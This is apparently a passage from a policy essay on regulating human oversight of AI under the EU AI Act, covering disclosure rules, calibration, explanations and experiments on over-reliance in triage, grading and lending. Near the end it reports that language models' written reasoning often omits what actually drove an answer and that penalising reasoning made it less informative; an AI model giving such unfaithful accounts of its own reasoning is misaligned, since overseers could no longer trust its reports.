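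The postponement is firm, at least as the law is written. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators set fixed dates that do not depend on the publication of standards. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them, and providers will have to interpret the Act for themselves.

Even in August 2028, the duties won't apply in full to every system. Older systems remain exempt as long as their design stays essentially the same, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Commission can limit many of the high-risk requirements where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027.

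For the next year, EU law will mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and will do little about how overseers use it. Until December 2027, pressure for better oversight must come mainly from other laws, purchase contracts, professional duties and codes. The Commission's voluntary AI Pact invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations early. A deployer with more bargaining power than the average customer could achieve more by refusing to buy a system without test results.

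### Matching the instrument to the problem

Four questions help a regulator choose. The first two concern whether a binding rule is needed and whom it should bind, and the last two concern what it should require.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could a wrong decision seriously harm someone who did not choose to use the system? | Use a binding rule | A code may be enough |
| Can the overseer remove the main causes of over-reliance? | Put the duty on the overseer, through a professional code with sanctions | Put the duty on the provider and the deployer |
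| Do errors usually come to light, and reach someone who can act on them? | Penalties after the event can work | Require tests before and during use |
| Can testers measure reliance against known answers? | Set a result that the deployer must reach | Set working conditions, such as time and access to records, and review them as methods improve |

The answers can conflict when the stakes are high but results are hard to measure. The stakes should usually count for more in that case, because a legal rule can still cover working conditions even if it cannot cover results.

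For example, a hospital might use a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency and lets a nurse accept or change the ranking. A patient whom the tool ranks too low may die in the waiting room without ever having been asked about the software. The nurse did not design the display and can't shorten the queue. The answers to the first two questions therefore point to a binding rule on the provider and the hospital.

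Staff will notice only some of the tool's errors. They will see a patient collapse in the waiting room, but may never connect a slow recovery with a two-hour delay. Patients ranked too high go unnoticed, although they take places that others need. The hospital should therefore test its nurses in advance by planting wrong rankings in closed files.

The law could then limit both the share of wrong rankings that nurses accept and the number of right ones they reject. A standard would describe the test, so experts could improve it without new legislation. A nursing code would still be useful for matters the test can't cover, such as when to reassess a patient who has been waiting for an hour.

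The AI Act classes this tool as high-risk because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. If the tool is also a medical device that needs outside certification, the product rules also apply to it from August 2028. If a hospital buys the tool before December 2027, those duties may never apply to the tool unless the provider redesigns it or the 2030 deadline for public authorities covers it. Such a hospital has good reason to write the test into the contract.

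A lawyer might use a chatbot to find precedents for a brief. If a citation is false, the client can lose money or even the case, and may not know that the lawyer used a chatbot. The stakes can be high, but the other answers are very different. The lawyer controls the main cause of the error, since she can look up and read every case before she signs. Her opponent has a strong incentive to check her citations, and the judge can punish her. Whether a cited case exists also has a definite answer.

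A professional duty backed by sanctions fits lawyers' use of AI for research well, and most legal systems already have one, so a new statute on citations would add little. The AI Act does not treat this research as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems for use by courts, not those that lawyers use to prepare a case.

The choice between legal rules and codes of conduct changes with small changes in the facts. A junior lawyer whose firm expects four briefs a day does not control how much time she has to check them, so the firm should share the duty and the penalty. A letter advising a client not to appeal may never reach an opponent or a judge. If the lawyer relied on a chatbot that misread the law, the client may lose a good claim without finding out. Sanctions after the event will miss most errors in such letters, so the profession would need to check a sample of them.

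## Deciding what a system must disclose

A bank that scores loan applications by computer could tell applicants that it does so, publish how often the scores prove right, or show its staff how certain each score is. All of these count as transparency, so a rule that requires only "transparency" lets the bank pick whichever costs it least. But some of these disclosures can make people worse at judging when to rely on the scores, so whoever drafts the rule has to decide on each one separately.

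### Notice that AI is in use

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This notice is partly meant to help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust in what the system tells them, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but Article 50 is. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

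Providers can choose the form of the notice, but one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own. Neither is a watermark that only software can read, calling a chatbot "assistant", or a general statement that services on a website use AI. The European Commission wants the notice repeated in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, but it also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see everywhere. It expects AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for and to identify themselves again at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

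Article 50(1) covers only systems that interact "directly" with people. The Commission therefore excludes back-end decision support, where the user sees an output but cannot interact with the system. If a bank clerk reads a risk score from a screen while talking to a loan applicant, neither of them is entitled to a notice under Article 50(1). Article 26(11) obliges deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them, but it does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

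Providers can also skip the notice where the use of AI is obvious. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, but its examples include diagnostic tools for trained health professionals and internal assistants for trained staff. Exempting these tools is reasonable because their users already know they are using AI, but it means Article 50(1) will do little about over-reliance among professionals. The clinicians in the knee-scan trial and the doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice all knew that the advice came from AI.

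### How labels change behaviour

Telling an expert that an output came from AI can make her less likely to correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five answers, already graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The grade was always wrong, because either four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, or only one was correct and it deserved 2. A checklist marked each answer right or wrong, so a teacher could find the fair grade by counting.

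A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points off on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.58 if they thought it came from AI. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds widened the difference to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of half a point.

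The label mattered less than the grade itself. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, they moved it only a little more than halfway to the correct grade, which they could have worked out in seconds. But the extra error from the AI label affected students whose grades were already too low, who most need a sceptical teacher.

It is unclear why this happened. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh grade because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. However, the researchers asked teachers about this only after the grading, and in both versions teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology seemed to defer most, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A deployer should not assume that the staff most confident with technology make the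 best overseers.

Labels also affect how people see whoever used the AI. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology. It fell further when a third party exposed someone who had not disclosed their use of AI. More than 5,000 people took part, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, according to *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025).

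These experiments measured trust in the person, not in the system, so they do not show whether anyone relied on AI outputs appropriately. In a follow-up, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traced the loss of trust to a sense that the person was working in an unusual way and was less committed and less authentic. The loss therefore does not seem to be a judgement about quality. A manager who admits using ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates may lose her team's trust even if the shortlist is better than one she would have made alone.

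This gives deployers a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose a bank loses 10 points on some scale of customer trust if it discloses that use, and 25 if it stays silent and is exposed. It can then expect to lose less trust by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. A legal duty to disclose would change this only if inspectors caught enough of the banks that stayed silent.

A short AI notice may reduce trust less than a long one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed notice, but readers checked sources more often with either kind. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line notice. If the result holds up, a one-line notice gets readers to check sources more often without reducing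 their trust.

### Whether people have a right to know

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks legislators have been too quick to grant a general right to know. In *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, she shares the goal of calibrated trust and calls for the right mix of trust and scepticism, but she objects that notice can upset that mix.

In *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?*, Lobel (2024) starts by asking what disclosure is for. If it is meant to improve accuracy or safety, legislators should check that it does, and some evidence suggests that it feeds algorithm aversion instead. In one experiment she cites, radiologists rated the same advice on chest X-rays as lower in quality when it carried an AI label. In another, people trusted an automated adviser less if it had replaced a human than if it had been there from the start. A patient who ignores a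 good insulin recommendation because a machine produced it is worse off for knowing. Lobel would therefore reconsider blanket duties to disclose AI use and require the use of AI where it consistently outperforms people.

The evidence for aversion to AI is mixed. Radiologists who rate advice as poor may still follow it, and the Greek teachers deferred more when they saw the AI label. These findings weaken the claim that notice generally makes people reject AI, but they support Lobel's demand that legislators test a notice before requiring it.

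The main reply is that notice protects people's autonomy even if it doesn't make their trust more accurate. techUK (2026), a British trade association, points out that people cannot object, appeal or correct an error if they don't know that AI was involved. They also can't see how their own actions affect the result. For example, an applicant who thinks a clerk disliked her may never look for a false entry in her credit file, but if she knows that a model processed the file, she can look for one and dispute it. Lobel includes dignity and control among the reasons for disclosure, but she wants people who defend these values to say how much accuracy or safety they would give up for them.

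Requiring notice often has little downside. Aversion does harm when the person who receives the notice can reject the advice, as the insulin patient can. A loan applicant can't reject her score, so if the notice makes her suspicious, she will probably request a review, which takes some staff time and may correct a mistake. The case for compulsory notice is therefore strongest for decision subjects. Patients who can ignore good advice also have a claim to know, but their notice should tell them how good the advice is.

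### How well the system performs

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) criticises proposals to disclose only a model's variables and weights, because a reader also needs to know what data the model learned from.

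Article 13 requires the provider to give this information to the deployer. It does not by itself require anyone to show any figure to the clerk who reads the score or to the applicant.

A deployer needs the figures mainly because the provider knows more about the product. The economist George Akerlof described the danger in 1970. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"), they will pay only for average quality. Sellers of good products then leave the market, and average quality falls.

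In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of this kind, with fixed prices, to see how disclosure affects buyers. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems without seeing its answer first. They earned 30 coins for a right answer and always learned whether they had been right. The pool of systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

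Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Bad systems made up 30%, 60% or 90% of the pool. At each level, 50 people saw no information and another 50 saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, to represent products that do well in tests and then fail on real cases because of poor training data. A seventh group, of 30 people, had a pool that was 90% bad but saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good system with certainty.

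The 60% case shows how much an imperfect label can do. A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average (90% of 30) and a bad one earns 4.5. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time, which earns 16.5 coins. Without labels, someone who picks a system at random can expect:

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins

That is 3 coins less than working alone. With labels, the person can ignore the four systems marked as less accurate. Of the six that remain, four are good and two are bad, so a labelled system is good with probability 2/3. The expected payoff is now:

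2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins

Delegating to a system with a high-accuracy label earns, on average, 3 coins more than working alone, even though one in three of these systems is bad. Without the label, delegating earns less than working alone.

Real participants benefited too, though less as bad systems became more common. The table compares each group with people who faced the same share of bad systems but saw no information.

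| Bad systems | Information shown | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Accuracy label | 36.4 |
| 60% | Accuracy label | 23.8 |
| 90% | Accuracy label | 8.0 (not significant) |
| 90% | Accuracy and data quality | 91.4 |

In the 60% market, the gain was a little less than one extra right answer in ten. The labels helped people choose better systems when they delegated, but did not significantly change how often they delegated. Even with labels, people chose bad systems about 15 percentage points more often than necessary. People without labels learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated how common bad systems were in the best market and underestimated it in the other two.

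The group with full information did much better than the others in the 90% market, but still relied on AI too little. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins each, the value of about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but they did not test these explanations. Seeing nine bad systems for every good one may also have made people distrust the whole market.

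The bad systems in the experiment were right only 15% of the time on yes/no questions, which is far worse than a coin toss, and few real products are that bad. Labels would matter less if the bad systems were merely mediocre. Participants also had to delegate without seeing the system's answer, so their position was closer to that of a hospital choosing software than a doctor judging its advice. The results therefore support giving performance figures to whoever chooses the system, as Article 13 requires. They give less reason to think that an overall accuracy figure will help an overseer decide which outputs to reject.

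A bare warning that a system makes mistakes gives overseers even less information. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people who received such a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. The warning seems to have made people look for errors without giving them a better idea of how many to expect.

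### How sure the system is in one case

An overseer with a queue of cases needs to know which outputs to check. A confidence figure can help if it is calibrated, which means that outputs with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Suppose a system produces 200 outputs:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 65% | 100 | 65 | 35 |

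If the overseer has time to check only half the outputs and catches every error in the ones she checks, she can find 35 of the 40 errors by checking the outputs with 65% confidence. If she checked 100 outputs at random, she would find about 20.

A rule on confidence figures should require them to separate likely errors from likely successes, as well as to be accurate on average. If the system gave all 200 outputs a confidence of 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 160 of them are right, but the overseer would not know which ones to check.

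Language models add a difficulty, because people judge a model's confidence from its prose. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model had assigned to them. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

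A provider could have the information an overseer needs while its product's wording conceals it. A rule could require the provider to show that the wording matches the system's track record, so that answers introduced with "certainly" are right more often than those introduced with "possibly".

In an online fact-checking experiment, people also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). They still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and overconfidence in their own judgement was a major reason. Making less effort on confident outputs is sensible if the confidence is calibrated, because it frees time for the doubtful ones. If the confidence is inflated, people will put too little effort into outputs they should check.

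Uncertain outputs may be the hardest to use. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI was certain but failed to take its advice into account properly when it was uncertain. Similarly, in the knee-scan trial, advice based on middling scores did more harm than good. Overseers may therefore need an instruction with each uncertain output, such as to read the original file before deciding.

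Inspectors can check calibration without understanding how the system works. They group past outputs by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. Out of 100 outputs with a stated confidence of 90%, a perfectly calibrated system will usually get between 84 and 96 right, so only a result outside that range is good evidence of a problem. Inspectors should repeat the check for each important type of case, because a system can be overconfident about one type and underconfident about another and still look calibrated overall.

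### What providers leave out

In theory, competition should make providers disclose everything without a rule, through a process economists call unravelling. If buyers can verify quality and disclosure is free, the best provider publishes its results. The next best then publishes too, so that buyers don't assume it is worse than it is, and each provider below it does the same. Eventually only the worst stay silent, and buyers can infer their low quality from that silence.

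In practice, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. Erlei and colleagues review research showing that sellers publish favourable facts, bury or delay the rest, or make products too complicated for buyers to compare. For example, makers of healthy food tend to use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. Compulsory labels made the unfavourable facts visible and shifted demand.

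A provider can also mislead buyers with true figures. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and the provider tests it on five samples of 100 cases each. The results will vary by chance, and the best of the five will be close to 85% on average. If the provider publishes only the best result, the disclosure is accurate but the buyer still expects too much of the tool.

Providers can also make a system look better than it is through their choice of metric. If 95% of borrowers repay their loans, a tool that approves everyone is 95% accurate but identifies none of the borrowers who will default. Article 13 requires providers to state their metrics but gives them considerable freedom to choose which ones.

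A rule can take away much of that freedom by requiring separate rates for each kind of mistake, the results of every test the provider ran, and at least one test on cases the provider did not select. Erlei and colleagues recommend standard templates or machine-readable labels with a few figures that people can act on, shown close to where they make the decision. They prefer this to exhaustive technical detail, which is also harder to enforce and audit.

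A fixed template can encourage providers to manipulate the figures they report. Public report cards in health care influenced patients' choices, but they also led medical providers to select patients by risk, which improves the figures without improving care. An AI provider could do the same by declaring difficult cases outside its system's intended purpose. The template should therefore require the deployer to state what share of its cases falls within the purpose for which the provider tested the system.

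### A disclosure for a credit-scoring tool

Suppose a bank uses a tool that estimates each applicant's chance of missing three payments within two years and flags those at 15% or more. The provider tested it on 50,000 past loans, 2,500 of which went to borrowers who missed three payments. The tool would have flagged 5,000 borrowers, including 1,500 of the 2,500 who missed three payments. Its accuracy is 91%, compared with 95% for a tool that never flags anyone, so a loan officer would learn nothing useful from the accuracy figure.

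Now an applicant with eight months of credit history receives an estimate of 22%. The loan officer could see this text beside the estimate:

> The tool estimates a 22% chance that this applicant will miss three payments within two years. It flags estimates of 15% or more. Treat this estimate with caution, because the applicant has less than a year of credit history. In tests, among borrowers with estimates between 20% and 25%, 24 of the 200 with such short histories (12%) missed three payments, compared with 201 of the 800 with longer histories (25%). About 3 in 10 borrowers the tool flags miss three payments, and it fails to flag 4 in 10 of all borrowers who miss three payments. The tests included only people who had received a loan. Before you decide, read the applicant's bank statements, which the tool does not use. You can override the flag without asking a supervisor.

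The applicant could receive this with the decision:

> We used an automated tool to help us decide on your loan application. A loan officer made the final decision and was free to disagree with its result. The tool uses your credit record and application form to estimate the chance that you will miss three payments within two years. It flagged your application as higher risk. In tests, about 7 in 10 of the borrowers it flagged did not miss three payments. It is less reliable for people with less than a year of credit history, which includes you. You can ask for a copy of the information we used, correct any mistakes, send us more information and have a different loan officer review the decision. The reasons for our decision are on the next page.

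The officer already knows that she is using a tool, so her version starts with the case in front of her. The figures for short credit histories matter most, because the 12% rate for that group is below the bank's threshold for a flag, so the flag on this applicant is probably a mistake. She could not see this from the combined figure for the 1,000 borrowers with estimates between 20% and 25%, because 225 of them missed three payments, which makes the tool look well calibrated.

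The applicant's version starts with the notice because she may not know that the bank used a tool. This version goes further than Article 26(11), which requires the bank only to tell her that it is using the system in her case. The error rate and the remark about short histories help her judge whether to ask for a review. If she applied through a chatbot, Article 50(1) would also require a notice at the start of the conversation.

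The bank should test the officer's version before adopting it. It could give some officers old files with the full text and others the same files with only the estimate. If the text works, the first group will override more of the mistaken flags on people with short histories, without overriding more of the correct ones.

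## Setting a standard for explanations

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant with eight months of credit history and sends her its reasons. People can want three things from such an explanation. It can be faithful, meaning that it states what actually drove the tool's output. It can help the overseer, here the loan officer, spot a mistake with less effort than assessing the application from scratch. And it can help the decision subject contest the outcome. Calls for "good explanations" usually mean all three, but an explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others.

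### One refusal, three explanations

The tool's estimate of 22% comes almost entirely from the applicant's short credit history and her three recent credit card applications. Her file also includes a phone payment missed by someone else with the same name, but this barely affects the estimate.

If the bank printed all 300 of the tool's inputs with the exact weight of each, the list would be faithful. But the officer would need longer to work through it than to assess the application herself, and the applicant would not know which input to dispute.

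Alternatively, the bank could have a language model write the officer a reason for the refusal, shown next to the relevant lines of the applicant's bank statements. The model writes that the repayments would take most of what she has left each month. The officer checks the lines, sees that she has €700 left and that the repayments are €150, and knows within a minute that the reason is wrong. This explanation helps the officer, but it isn't faithful, because the scoring tool never used the bank statements. It also doesn't help the applicant, because the bank doesn't share it with her.

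Finally, the bank could send the applicant a letter giving the missed phone payment as its reason for refusing her. She can contest this reason because she can prove the debt isn't hers. But the letter isn't faithful, and an officer who reads the same reason can't tell from the file that the entry belongs to someone else. The applicant may get the loan if the bank has to reconsider the refusal once its stated reason fails. If the bank only has to correct the file and run the tool again, she will get nearly the same estimate and a second refusal.

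### The results that changed expectations

When a system is much more accurate than the people overseeing it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at judging its answers. Researchers used to expect that explanations would make overseers more discerning, because people would notice a bad reason and reject the output. Many experiments seemed to confirm this, since people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions, but in nearly all of them the system was much more accurate than the people. In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51.1% alone, the system 87.0% and the two together 74.6%.

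Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, and some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighting on the words that mattered or, for the logic questions, a short written argument. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

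On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the system scored 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighting, scored 88%. The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people did somewhat better with explanations when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, so people learned to rely on it less.

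Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but people did no better with these than with the automatic highlighting. The team also showed the case for both possible answers when the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. One likely reason is that a person who doubts an answer still has to find the right one.

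Explanations of a faulty system gave clinicians little extra benefit. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour's team tested explanations, which regulators had recently recommended as a remedy for AI errors. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with ordinary AI predictions and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

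Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations may have recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful benefit is still possible, but the trial gives little reason to depend on explanations.

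The markings on the screen showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but most of the harm still occurred. An explanation can be faithful and still do little to help an overseer who doesn't recognise a bad reason or doesn't look closely enough to see it.

### When a check is worth making

These results may occur because the mere presence of an explanation persuades people. They may take an explanation as a sign of competence, or read the argument for one answer first and then stay close to that answer. Either habit would make people more likely to accept outputs, whether right or wrong.

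Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this makes over-reliance look more inevitable than it is. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often without realizing it. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new reason to check.

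A small calculation shows what an explanation has to achieve. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, a missed error costs the equivalent of 50 minutes, and a check catches 80% of errors. The value of a check is then:

0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4 minutes

An overseer who wants to keep the total cost down will check only if it takes her less than four minutes.

| Time per check | Expected cost if she checks | Expected cost if she doesn't | Errors that get through |
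|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 7 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 4 | 5 | 2% |

An explanation that shortens the check from six minutes to five doesn't change her decision, although she might well call it helpful in a survey. If an explanation shortens the check to three minutes, she starts checking, and the share of errors that get through falls from 10% to 2%.

The same calculation shows how an explanation can backfire. If its fluency leads her to believe that only 5% of outputs are wrong, a check will seem worth only two minutes, and she will skip one that takes three. An explanation can also draw her attention to the wrong part of the file. If her three-minute check then catches only half the errors, it is worth 2.5 minutes, so it isn't worth making.

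Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a coloured line along the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily. In the largest mazes, 50 squares across, it reduced over-reliance. When the researchers wrote out the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was higher than with the line and about the same as with no explanation. The directions contained the same information but took much more work to use.

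In an experiment, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

This account fits the earlier failures reasonably well. Bansal's participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighting could save them little effort. A clinician who wants to verify a marking on an X-ray still has to read the X-ray.

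But explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes, because a line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. Some steps in official decisions are almost as easy to check. If the bank tells the officer that the tool counted a missed phone payment, and links to the original record, she can check the name and address on it in seconds. She has no similar way to check a forecast that someone will default next year. A regulator can therefore expect explanations to expose false facts and faulty sums, but should expect much less from them when the error is in the forecast itself.

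### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give supporting details with an answer, even when nobody asks for them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these details affect people, and whether links to sources have a different effect. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered any given question correctly. For each question, participants saw one response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

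| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. People accepted wrong answers so often overall because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which the wrong answer seems more plausible.

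Whether adding explanations to links helps depends on how often the system is right. With Theta's 50% accuracy, people got 52.6% of questions right when they saw only links and 51.5% when they also saw explanations. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a system that was right 90% of the time, they would score 69.2% with links alone and 74.2% with both. Adding explanations gives the higher score once the system is right more than about 57% of the time. A regulator who mainly wants overseers to catch errors would therefore leave explanations out, while one who wants as many correct decisions as possible might keep them.

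This may be why explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI.

Links seem to help because they make checking quicker, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Opening links roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.1 minutes to 2.1. People chose whether to look, so part of the difference may reflect how careful they were to begin with.

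All the sources in the experiment were real, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search tools often make statements that their sources don't support, and that chatbots have invented sources. Some of their participants trusted an answer more simply because it came with links. A rule that required links without requiring anyone to check them could make wrong answers more convincing.

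Contradictions in an explanation gave people another clue that an answer was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at just under half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions could account for some of this gap.

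### What written reasoning leaves out

Theta's explanations were arguments that an answer was correct, not records of how a model had arrived at it, but readers easily mistake one for the other. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they made of its explanations. Nine took the explanations, at least in part, as descriptions of how ChatGPT had reached its answers, especially when it set out its work step by step. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

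Kim and colleagues cite several recent studies that support the sceptics, finding that language models' explanations were often unfaithful. Their own method shows how easily this happens. To produce the wrong responses, they told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it why that answer was correct, and it gave a fluent argument each time. The researchers' instruction was the main cause of the wrong answer, but participants read only an argument about populations or mammals.

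Developers can also make the problem worse by training a model based on how its reasoning reads. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning had made that reasoning less informative.

A regulator who wants to know what drove an output should change the input and compare the results. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and a tester submits the same application with two different postcodes. If the model approves one and refuses the other, and its written reasons never mention the postcode, those reasons omit a factor that affected the decision. The tester can establish this without understanding how the model works internally. However, the test can only reveal influences that someone thinks to try.

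### Choosing among explanations that disagree

In the cases discussed so far, the person giving the explanation had no reason to mislead anyone. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that this is often untrue in the cases lawmakers care about. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, but a bank that has refused a loan has to explain its decision to an applicant who may use the explanation in a complaint.

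The bank can choose from many ways to explain a decision. Most complex models don't produce reasons for their outputs, so developers apply a separate method to the finished model. Some methods, such as LIME and SHAP, attribute a share of the output to each input. LIME makes small changes to the person's data and measures how the output changes, while SHAP compares the person with a reference group. Other methods produce counterfactuals, which are changes that would have led to a different output, such as a higher income.

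These methods can produce different explanations for the same person. Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to one model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP assigned a large share of the responsibility to the first of 12 inputs, while another method assigned the largest share to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. In a simple constructed example, changing SHAP's reference group moved almost all of the responsibility from one input to another.

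The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. A bank with two equally accurate models could therefore choose the one that produces more convenient reasons.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who would have got it with either four more months of credit history or a different postcode. Both explanations would be accurate, but the bank will prefer to write to her about the credit history, because mentioning the postcode might prompt a complaint about discrimination.

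Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model has no single true reason for an output, and that inspectors should ignore the provider's explanations. An inspector who can run cases through the system can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups. If legislators aren't willing to leave the deployer any discretion, they should forbid complex models for the purpose and require ones simple enough for people to read. The researchers expect simple models to be harder to manipulate but say they know of no study that has tested this.

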